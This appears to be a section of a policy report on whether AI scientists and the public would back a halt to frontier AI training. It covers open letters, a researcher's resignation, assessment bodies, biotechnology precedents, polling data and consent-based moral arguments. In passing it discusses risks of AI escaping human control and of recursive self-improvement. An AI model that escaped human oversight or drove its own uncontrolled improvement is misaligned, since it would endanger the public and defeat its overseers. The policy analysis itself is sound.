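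An organizer who wants a long list will therefore weaken the text, and readers can infer only that the signatories accept the weakest demand. Since July, AI researchers have known that more than a thousand insiders want a way to slow down, but not how many would use it today. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, commented that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at all the companies can see that the rest "also think we need to slow this down". The letter could not show them that, because its signatories included Hadfield and Sawyer.

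A vague request is not always a compromise, however. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, seems to want exactly what the letter requested. She calls deliberate pacing a heavy-handed measure that may never be needed, but thinks nobody could invent a safe version of it in the middle of a crisis. A mild statement can also be a first step toward a stronger one. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, signed the July letter and later endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Jacob Coxon also signed the letter, and left Anthropic in protest six weeks later.

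### A longer text with fewer names

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) spelled out what governments should do. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. At least four of them had signed the July letter.

They argue that AI could soon speed up its own development. A few thousand people work on frontier AI today. A company that automated their work could run enough copies of its models to add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would build better models, which would do still better research. Years of progress might then take months or less. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by GovAI, one of the research groups involved, they cite as evidence Anthropic's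 own estimate that its systems did 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. They also accept that hardware shortages, tasks that resist automation, and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent this.

InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists the researchers' proposals. Companies would have to admit auditors and report how much of their research they had automated. Governments would set safety requirements, limit how fast capabilities could grow, and monitor risky experiments, which they would have the power to interrupt. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* that the researchers also want a way to cut back or suspend AI development when a company fails to meet the safety criteria.

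The paper's proposal amounts to a conditional halt, which is much more than the July signatories requested. OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, which is remarkable, but the company authors signed in a personal capacity, so their employers have promised nothing. The paper also doesn't show that the 1,300 people who signed in July would support a conditional halt.

### Resignations as costly signals

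Critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, or to attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. The employees' letters do little to dispel this suspicion, since anyone hoping to profit from hype would be glad to sign. Economists call an action a costly signal when an insincere person would be unlikely to take it because they would lose too much. Resigning from a company whose shares are about to make its staff rich is a good candidate for such a signal.

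Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years working on the early stages of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he called on other employees to rethink their work. He had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Other researchers had left over safety before him, but those from Google had worked there for years and presumably received their shares.

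His sacrifice was incomplete, because he still owned shares in OpenAI and stood to gain if his warnings made AI look more powerful and valuable. He told an audience at Stanford in November that this stake was "blood money" but that he liked money. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that after people mocked him for it, he promised to give the value of the shares to AI safety organizations. His post also brought him fame, which could tempt an insincere person. It had over 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026).

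Two colleagues who had kept their jobs publicly backed Coxon the same night. Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced models, said that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon claimed that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. If he is right, insiders are still more worried than they are willing to say, and each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually, soon warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He also announced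 that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit to work on reducing the risks.

A costly signal such as a resignation is evidence of sincerity, but a sincere person can be wrong, and a resignation doesn't tell anyone what to do. Forlini complained that Coxon had left the public frightened and without a remedy. *KI-Experte erneuert Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (news.at, 2026, in German) reported that a month later Coxon still thought "perhaps" some kind of slowdown at the frontier was necessary. By November he was more definite, and thought Anthropic should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement.

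Resigning also has a drawback for the cause, because a company that loses its most worried employees has fewer people left who might refuse to carry out a dangerous training run. But Coxon gained an audience that he would not have had as an employee. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that the speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify at the council's October hearing on AI.

### Assessment bodies

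Governments may find letters and resignations easy to dismiss, since the scientists involved are self-selected. An assessment body has more authority because governments help select its members, who review the evidence together and report what the field knows.

The main scientific assessment of AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit in Britain. Bengio led the 96 experts who wrote the first full edition, published in early 2025, and 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) considers the report the best available synthesis of the evidence. But he argues that forming a consensus on policy is a different task, and that no established body does it for AI.

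In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members must produce reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. That autumn, Bommasani thought the panel's function was still unclear and that its future might be in doubt after Trump's remarks at the United Nations in September.

Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, to build consensus. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors discuss a question until they reach reasoned agreement instead of voting on it. Where they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and record the dissent. He expects two objections, that AI researchers disagree too much and that the conference should stay out of policy. He also raises a more serious problem,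 which is that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding and has people from industry among its leaders. He thinks rules on conflicts of interest could manage this. They might be enough for most questions, but a halt would directly threaten the sponsors' main business.

Scientific assessment bodies can estimate how likely a danger is, how good the evidence is, and whether anyone has a reliable method of controlling advanced models. They avoid recommending a halt, partly because their mandates exclude it. The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and the IPCC tries to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments that disagree about AI can all accept a body that makes no recommendations, but some would leave one that told them to stop. AI experts also have no special authority to decide how much delay in medicine or economic growth is worth accepting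 in return for less risk, even if they know how much risk a halt would remove.

A body that makes no recommendations could still help to sustain a halt. If the law put the burden of proof on developers, the body would only have to report whether scientists agreed that training was safe, because legislators would already have made the political decision.

Slowness is a bigger problem. The IPCC produced six main reports in its first 37 years, and governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol nine years after founding the panel. The first International AI Safety Report took over a hundred people many months. An assessment on that schedule, with a cutoff in March 2026, would have recorded that AI did 1% of Anthropic's AI research unaided. By August, the company put the figure at 26%. Shorter, more frequent reports would help, though they would leave less time to resolve disagreements.

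### Two fields that restrained themselves

Biologists have several times asked their own field to hold back without waiting for a standing assessment body. Two of those calls, fifty years apart, are useful comparisons for AI. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumor viruses into them. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them researchers, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules, which allowed experiments in laboratories whose containment matched the estimated risk but kept the most dangerous ones off limits. In 1976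 the US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into guidelines for the research it funded.

In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 coauthors warned in the journal *Science* about mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. They wrote that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They asked scientists not to make such bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Their proposal allowed research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs. Adamala and some of her coauthors had themselves hoped to create mirror cells.

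| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who did the work** | Mostly academics on public grants | Mostly academics on grants | A few companies |
| **How close the danger was** | Scientists could already do the experiments | At least a decade away | Experts disagree |
| **What people would give up** | A few kinds of experiment | Whole mirror organisms | The next generation of products |
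| **What would end the restraint** | Agreed safety rules | Compelling evidence of safety | No agreed condition |

Commerce is the largest difference between the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments and a halt to AI training. Nobody was selling the products of recombinant DNA then. Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter, cofounded the biotechnology company Genentech only in 1976. A biologist who obeyed the moratorium might lose a discovery to a rival, but had no investors to answer to, and public funders could later enforce the rules by withholding grants. Homeland Security Newswire argues that scientific rivals may manage to restrain themselves but that commercial ones rarely do, and cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under competitive pressure from Airbus. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, has investors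 who want it to carry on.

Some of the conditions for joint restraint hold for AI. Far fewer people have to agree than in biology, because only a handful of companies can afford frontier training, whereas any competent laboratory could splice genes. Some of those raising the alarm also do the research, as in 1974 and 2024. But Pachocki and Clark work for companies with shareholders and rivals, so they have less control over that research than Berg's cosigners had over their own experiments.

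The biologists also made narrow requests that left most of their field alone, so fewer colleagues had something to lose. A halt to all frontier training would not be narrow in this way. A ban on recursive self-improvement would come closer, since companies could keep selling and improving models as long as people did the research. But recursive self-improvement would be harder to define than a mirror bacterium, because AI already does part of that research and there is no obvious line between assisting with research and doing it. The September paper also proposes secure, isolated environments for automated research, similar to the containment laboratories that allowed biologists to resume their experiments after seven months.

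Some biologists later concluded that the alarm that led to Asilomar had been a mistake. They included James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. The feared hazards had not appeared, and authorities had relaxed the guidelines. Opponents of a halt can cite this as a warning against acting on speculation. Supporters can answer that the precaution did little harm, because the moratorium was short and had a clear way to end. A halt in AI might last longer and might not have a clear way to end.

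### How feasible this route is in December 2026

Most leading AI scientists are unlikely to jointly demand a halt to all frontier training in the near future. No major scientific statement since March 2023 has called for one, and in AI Impacts' latest survey only 9% of researchers wanted progress to be much slower. Even the three pioneers who shared the 2018 Turing Award don't publicly agree. Yann LeCun, the third, took no part in the September paper that Hinton and Bengio cowrote, as HotNews.ro reports in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*.

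Scientists could realistically unite behind a narrower demand that no company automate AI research beyond a stated point until outsiders have confirmed that it can do so safely. Senior scientists at rival companies have already put their names to most of its elements. They still need a short text with a definite limit, and an organizer who collects signatures privately and publishes them together, so that nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has to go first. Governments would learn more from even a few hundred names on such a text than from the 1,324 on the July letter, because each signatory would have accepted the same limit.

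Scientists who agree on restraint would still need someone to enforce it. The scientists at Asilomar could write their own rules and rely on a public funder to back them. AI researchers would have to persuade their employers or a government. Coxon told AFP in November that only political action would slow the companies down.

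## What the public says in opinion polls

Elected politicians are more likely to slow AI companies down if voters want them to. In September 2026 alone, the share of Americans who told pollsters that AI development should stop ranged from "very few" to 68%. Most of that range comes from differences in the questions. Some pollsters asked people to choose between stopping and slowing down, while others asked them only to approve or reject a pause. Many more have asked only whether people are worried about AI, and support for a halt would have to start with that worry.

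### Worry

The Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan research organization, has asked Americans since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited or more concerned. (Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently.) The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. It reached 52% in summer 2023 and was 52% again in June 2026, after three years of warnings about AI and large improvements in the models.

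Poll results on extinction vary widely depending on how much danger respondents have to see to count as worried. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for the news outlet Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. But in an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who thinks the risk is moderate would count as worried in the first two polls but not in the third.

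In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) had already found that most Americans believed AI could threaten civilization.

Many people worry more about other risks. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* that his main concern was job losses, including his own. He could imagine self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. A halt to frontier training might not help him much, since companies could keep improving self-driving trucks without building a more capable general model.

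### Too fast

Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was developing too fast. Pew Research Center asked in February and published the results in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Economist and the polling company YouGov asked in May, and Tech Newsday reported the results in *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked in late September.

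| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, May | 71% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |

These polls establish only that a clear majority thought AI was moving too fast throughout the year. They don't establish that alarm rose in the spring and fell again by the fall, because the pollsters used different methods. YouGov surveys people who have volunteered for its online panel, whereas Pew and AP-NORC recruit theirs at random. Pew also recorded 16% as not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, so almost everyone in its poll picked one of them. Excluding unsure respondents raises Pew's "too fast" share from 63% to 75% (63 out of 84). Between February and September, the figure therefore rose by one point if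 unsure respondents are excluded, or fell by eleven if they are included.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, close to its 2023 level of 40%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed the same 1,241 people in late winter and again in early summer. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, so people became much more hostile to one local consequence of AI without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general. Both rounds of interviews came before the warnings from company insiders in September.

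### Slower, but not stopped

People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to intervene. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said it would be bad, leaving about a third who said neither.

CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, a few days after Amodei's essay on pacing appeared. Respondents tended to want AI development slowed, but very few wanted it stopped completely (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). More of them thought the government should restrict AI than promote it. Their main reasons for not stopping were that AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs and that the United States had to develop it faster than China.

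It is hard for the United States to slow down and stay ahead of China unless China slows down too. A voter who wants both might accept a halt that binds both countries and reject one that binds only the United States. Pollsters seldom separate the two kinds of halt, although the difference is crucial for any international agreement. The closest question to one about a treaty came in a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors government oversight of AI. The question was about international coordination on AI standards, which is far less than a treaty with China to stop training. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 55% supported such coordination and 26% opposed it.

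### Stopping

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, commissioned one of the most detailed surveys on stopping AI. The research firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The institute reported that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reported that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

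The institute presented the other side of the argument as well as its own. Respondents read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics feared extreme risks, and they rated reasons for and against building the technology. But they also read that many researchers thought expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. Few members of the public would have known this, and it makes a pause sound more urgent.

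A bigger problem is that respondents could support several policies at once. An immediate pause had 64% support and "slow, heavily regulated" development had 73%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and regulated development afterwards. That explanation works less well for the respondents who knew least about AI, because 39% of them supported unrestricted development even though an immediate pause was among the group's three favorite policies. Some of them were probably agreeing with whatever policy they were asked about.

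Researchers can cancel out this tendency to agree by asking a question both ways. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), respondents rated two opposite statements from 1 to 7, one in favor of government rules to slow AI and one against them. The researchers reversed the second score, so a person who strongly agreed with both statements would get a 7 and a 1, which average to a neutral 4. The three statements about bans, including one on AI "smarter than humans", were not paired with opposites.

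In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported a temporary pause on advanced AI together with a permanent ban on superintelligence, while 25% opposed them. The firm published its results the day after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so it almost certainly did most of its interviews before his warning spread.

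Politico's poll a week later found much less support. It offered two positions, which Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* paraphrases. One was that AI is good enough already and further development should pause to reduce the risks, and the other was that development should continue because it would bring significant benefits. In the United States 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. Support was lower because this poll showed voters what they would give up, whereas the first had asked them to judge a proposal on its own.

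### What happens when the alternative changes

The AI Policy Institute's June poll shows most clearly how much support for a halt depends on the alternative offered. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy, which would amount to a halt, was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. At least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) therefore preferred a ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to standards. The institute interpreted the first result more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition.

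Support for a ban on local data centers also depended on the alternative. The institute worded the ban identically both times, but 57% backed it when the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, and 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards. Opposition to data centers is therefore a poor measure of support for a halt.

However, the 21% probably understates how far voters would go. The standards on offer would have required safeguards to stop AI from escaping human control. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for much more capable models, so a government that strictly enforced such a standard might have to stop companies from building them. Many voters would apparently accept this. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful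 systems. People seem more willing to support a halt that lasts until a condition is met than one described as a "ban".

The institute also asked about government oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. That 19-point range is narrower than the 42-point swing on the ban, so opinion on oversight looks more settled. Opinion on oversight is also far steadier than the public's estimates of extinction risk, which can fall sharply when the question is reworded.

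### China and medicine

Opponents of a halt usually argue that China would overtake the United States. A survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that this prospect could weaken support for restrictions, but 66% of Americans still preferred policies that limit rapid development. The AI Policy Institute tested five versions of the argument on 1,118 Americans in September 2023, and most respondents rejected every one, according to Vox. In one version, 67% wanted to limit how powerful AI models could become even if American companies risked falling behind China, and 14% disagreed.

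Those results come from a sponsor that favors limits, but Fox News found something similar. In its December 2025 survey, about 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach, while about 2 in 10 preferred a rapid one meant to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Fox News Poll*). However, "careful" is an easy word to choose, and companies that are racing also describe themselves that way.

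The argument is stronger among Trump's voters. According to InfoCom, nearly half of them told Politico's pollsters that the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. Many other Americans don't have a firm view about China that the argument could draw on. When Annenberg asked what effect AI would have on American competition with China, 30% weren't sure, a larger share than for any of the other 12 subjects on its list.

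The promise of medical progress appeals to more people. In the same survey, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% expected it to be bad, making this the only one of the 13 subjects on which optimists outnumbered pessimists. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Most respondents still wanted a pause. Nobody can tell from these results how many would change their minds if a halt visibly delayed a treatment. Pollsters could test this better by randomly dividing a sample, describing such a delay to only one half, and comparing support for a pause between the two halves.

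### Wide support and strong support

A politician also wants to know how many people would change their vote over the issue. Suppose 48% of voters want a pause and 31% want development to continue, as in Politico's poll. If 1 in 20 of the first group would change their vote over it, but 1 in 10 of the second, then a candidate who supports a pause gains 2.4% of the electorate and loses 3.1%, a net loss despite taking the more popular position.

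Polls on urgency only partly measure how much voters prioritize AI. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) found that in May 2026, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. But respondents can call every issue urgent, so measuring salience requires asking them to rank AI against prices, immigration and the other issues on which candidates differ. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this is as much a prediction about other people as a statement of their own priorities.

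Voters who do care about AI may not know which party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally.

Opinions about AI are also only moderately stable. Annenberg asked the same people twice, only about four months apart, and correlated their answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 would mean that the first answer was no guide to the second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centers. This suggests that many people answer on the spot and that a good campaign from either side could still move them. If the 22% who didn't know in Politico's poll all came to favor continued development, supporters of a pause would be in a narrow minority.

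#### Party

Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the gap varies. The AI Policy Institute found a gap of only two to six points on most of its main safety questions in June. In late September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In Politico's poll, 58% of voters on the left and 44% of Trump's voters wanted a pause.

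Some Republicans may have followed Trump, who publicly rejected a slowdown in September, but the polls' questions differed too much to establish this. Earlier that month, 63% of Republicans in the Data for Progress poll had backed a pause and a ban. Trump's voters were also closely divided in Politico's poll, with only 40% wanting development to continue.

#### Age

In the Economist/YouGov poll, people aged 65 and over were the most likely to say AI was moving too fast, at 79%. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of that age group were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of people aged 18 to 34. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists only 215 respondents in the younger group, but a 32-point gap is too large to be sampling error.

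In AP-NORC's poll, by contrast, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Likewise, 65% of people under 30 in the ABC poll said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Part of the explanation may be how pollsters recruit people. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute used panels of online volunteers, while AP-NORC, ABC and Gallup used panels recruited at random. Young people who volunteer for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology. Recruitment can't be the whole explanation, though. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, which reports a poll of registered voters, also found that people over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too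 fast. Older people may object more to the speed of change, and younger people to its consequences for their own lives.

### Other countries

Politico's pollsters asked more than 2,000 people in each of six countries the same question about a pause: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Support ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and between 31% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue. The margin of error was 2.2 points in each country, so most of these differences are too small to mean much. Europeans were no keener on a pause than Americans, even though it would hurt their own industry less, since most of the leading AI companies are in the United States.

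Opinion in China matters more for a joint halt, and much less is known about it. In 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents told Ipsos that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 36% in the Netherlands, according to *Ipsos longitudinal data* (2026), a note on figures collected by Stanford University. The Chinese public could still support a halt, because people can like the AI products they use and not want anyone to build superintelligence. Online surveys in China tend to reach people who are richer and more urban than average, and some respondents may be reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes.

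*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) polled 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China and Taiwan, but it is mainly about military AI and excludes India, Japan and Russia. Even a good poll would be little help in predicting what the Chinese government will do, because it does not depend on elections.

### How many Americans support a halt

The answer depends on which alternatives a supporter has to turn down.

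| What respondents accepted | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | AI Policy Institute | 82% |
| A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Common Dreams, on Data for Progress | 68% |
| An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Future of Life Institute | 64% |
| A pause, rather than continued development | The Blaze, on Politico | 48% |
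| A temporary ban, rather than mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute | 21% |

About two-thirds of Americans support a halt if that includes everyone who approves of a pause when asked about it alone. The 82% figure overstates support, because the condition would still let companies train better models that fell short of human intelligence. Support is about one-fifth if it includes only people who would still choose a halt when they could have mandatory safety standards instead. That figure comes from a single poll of likely voters in June, and support may have grown since.

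The strict reading is a better guide to a contested vote, because opponents of a halt can offer safety standards as a compromise. If voters came to believe that no standard could make the next models safe, many of the 42% or more who count as supporters only under the looser reading might move toward a halt.

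## How public worry becomes a moral demand

Many of the voters who tell pollsters they want a pause would settle for safety standards, because they are comparing policies. Campaigners for a halt want them to treat it as a question of right and wrong instead. They argue that companies building AI they can't reliably control are gambling with other people's lives, which is wrong in the same way that drunk driving is wrong even when the driver gets home safely. Advocates call this view moral clarity. If enough people shared it, politicians would find it harder to satisfy them with a compromise, and engineers might hesitate to say where they work.

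### The argument from consent

Activists shouted "We did not consent" at a technology industry dinner in London in the fall of 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. The argument behind that complaint has five steps.

1. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death unless they have agreed to it or have some other good reason to accept it.
2. Frontier training exposes everyone to such a risk.
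3. Most people have not agreed to it, and nobody can opt out.
4. They have no other good reason to accept it.
5. Companies should therefore stop until they have removed the risk or obtained the public's agreement.

People who put the chance of disaster at 2% or at 50% can all accept the five steps. Experts have disagreed about the number for a decade, so an argument that doesn't depend on it is useful to a movement.

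The first objection is that all technology imposes risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians and airlines endanger people who live under flight paths, and neither asks permission. If consent were always necessary, people could hardly do anything. In 2003, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed instead that people may expose someone to a risk if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Pedestrians mostly benefit from a society with cars, and they can vote on speed limits. AI companies can argue that everyone will benefit from AI too, but the public has had little say in the rules, the owners stand to gain far more than most other people, and nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction. Under Hansson's test, the companies would have to justify the risk they impose, which they have not had to do so far, though this is a weaker requirement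 than the activists claim.

Some patients would die waiting for cures that a halt delayed, and they haven't consented to it. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would otherwise prevent one in twenty of those deaths, a one-year halt would lead to 3 million more deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about 82 million of the people now alive, on average, so the halt would save lives overall if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.04 points. If AI would otherwise prevent half of all deaths, the halt would need to reduce the risk by nearly 0.4 points. Both reductions are small, but a halt that didn't reduce the risk at all would lose lives overall.

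Advocates of a halt can also answer that endangering people is worse than failing to save them. Doctors may not test a dangerous drug on unwilling patients, however many others it might save. This reply is weakened by the fact that a government that imposed a halt would be stopping others from trying to save the sick. Still, drug regulators do the same whenever they keep an untested medicine off the market, and few people think they are wrong to do so.

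The claim that the exact probability doesn't matter can't be literally true, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone would not justify stopping anything useful. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial hazards, published limits in 2001 that give some idea of how high a risk might be too high. It considered a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. It set the limit for a single accident killing 50 or more people at 1 in 5,000 a year.

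The lowest estimate from the forecasters' panel was the superforecasters' 0.1% by 2030, or about 1 in 4,000 a year, for a catastrophe that would kill at least 800 million people. That is slightly over the British limit for an accident that kills 50. For an individual, it could mean a risk as low as 1 in 40,000 a year, which is within the limit but well above the level at which regulators stop worrying. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least a hundred times the individual limit. The exact number therefore matters less than critics suppose, provided it falls within the range that experts defend.

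The argument is less useful for deciding what counts as consent. Eight billion people will never agree unanimously. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for strong public buy-in but doesn't specify how to measure it. Pull The Plug, the British group whose members interrupted the dinner, wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies. Its *About Us* explains that ordinary people would hear from experts and make binding decisions. But a British assembly couldn't consent on behalf of people in Kenya, and it might vote to continue training. A campaigner whose case rests entirely on consent has to accept that result, so anyone who would still oppose training after a fair vote in its favor is relying on some other argument.

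Even if training is wrong, a halt might not protect anyone, since a careless rival might carry on. Companies often defend themselves by pointing to such rivals, and advocates of a halt reply that other people's wrongdoing is no excuse for one's own. That may be a good answer for an engineer deciding whether to resign, but a legislator also has to know whether rivals would comply with a halt.

### How a norm spreads

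In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how moral demands of this kind become rules that governments follow. In the first stage, emergence, a few committed people whom they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that a familiar practice is wrong. In the second, a cascade, governments quickly adopt the new standard, often under little pressure at home, because others have and they want to look respectable. In the third, internalization, people follow the norm without thinking about it. Few politicians today, for example, would reopen the question of whether women should vote.

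In a cascade, each state that adopts a norm brings in others, much as each signature on an open letter brings in the next. Finnemore and Sikkink thought that the tipping point rarely came before about a third of states had adopted a norm, but that some states count for more than others. The states that count most are those without which the norm can't achieve its purpose. Campaigners against landmines could manage without the United States, Russia and China. They started an international campaign in 1992, and more than 120 governments signed a treaty in 1997. The treaty still did much good because the governments that signed had mines of their own to give up. But if 120 governments signed a halt to frontier training without the United States and China, nearly all frontier training would continue.

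Sikkink and Margaret Keck also found that transnational campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and when the chain from cause to victim is short. The chain is very short for landmines, but for extinction by AI it is long and experts dispute most of the links. Campaigners may give the attack on Hugging Face so much attention because it is a real example of one link.

The norm against frontier training is still at the first stage. Many norm entrepreneurs are promoting it, but neither of the two governments whose support matters most has backed it.

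### What moral conviction does to people

Psychologists have studied how people change when they come to see an issue in moral terms. Linda Skitka, who has led much of this work, measures moral conviction by asking people how much their position on an issue reflects their core moral beliefs, rather than how strongly they hold it. Two people may oppose a tax equally strongly, one because it would ruin her business and the other because he considers it theft.

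Skitka and Christopher Bauman reported in 2008 that people with stronger moral convictions about the issues in American presidential elections were more likely to vote, after allowing for party loyalty and the strength of their opinions. This is encouraging for a movement with wide but shallow support. In the earlier example of a candidate who lost votes by backing a popular pause, only 1 in 20 supporters of the pause would switch their vote over the issue. If moral conviction raised that to 1 in 10, the candidate's net loss of 0.7% of the electorate would become a net gain of 1.7%.

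The drawback is that morally convinced people compromise less. In experiments that Skitka, Bauman and Edward Sargis published in 2005, groups whose members disagreed about an issue they saw as moral had more trouble agreeing even on a procedure for settling it. Timothy Ryan found in 2017 that people who saw their opinions as moral disliked compromises and punished politicians who accepted them, and some would give up money to avoid helping the other side.

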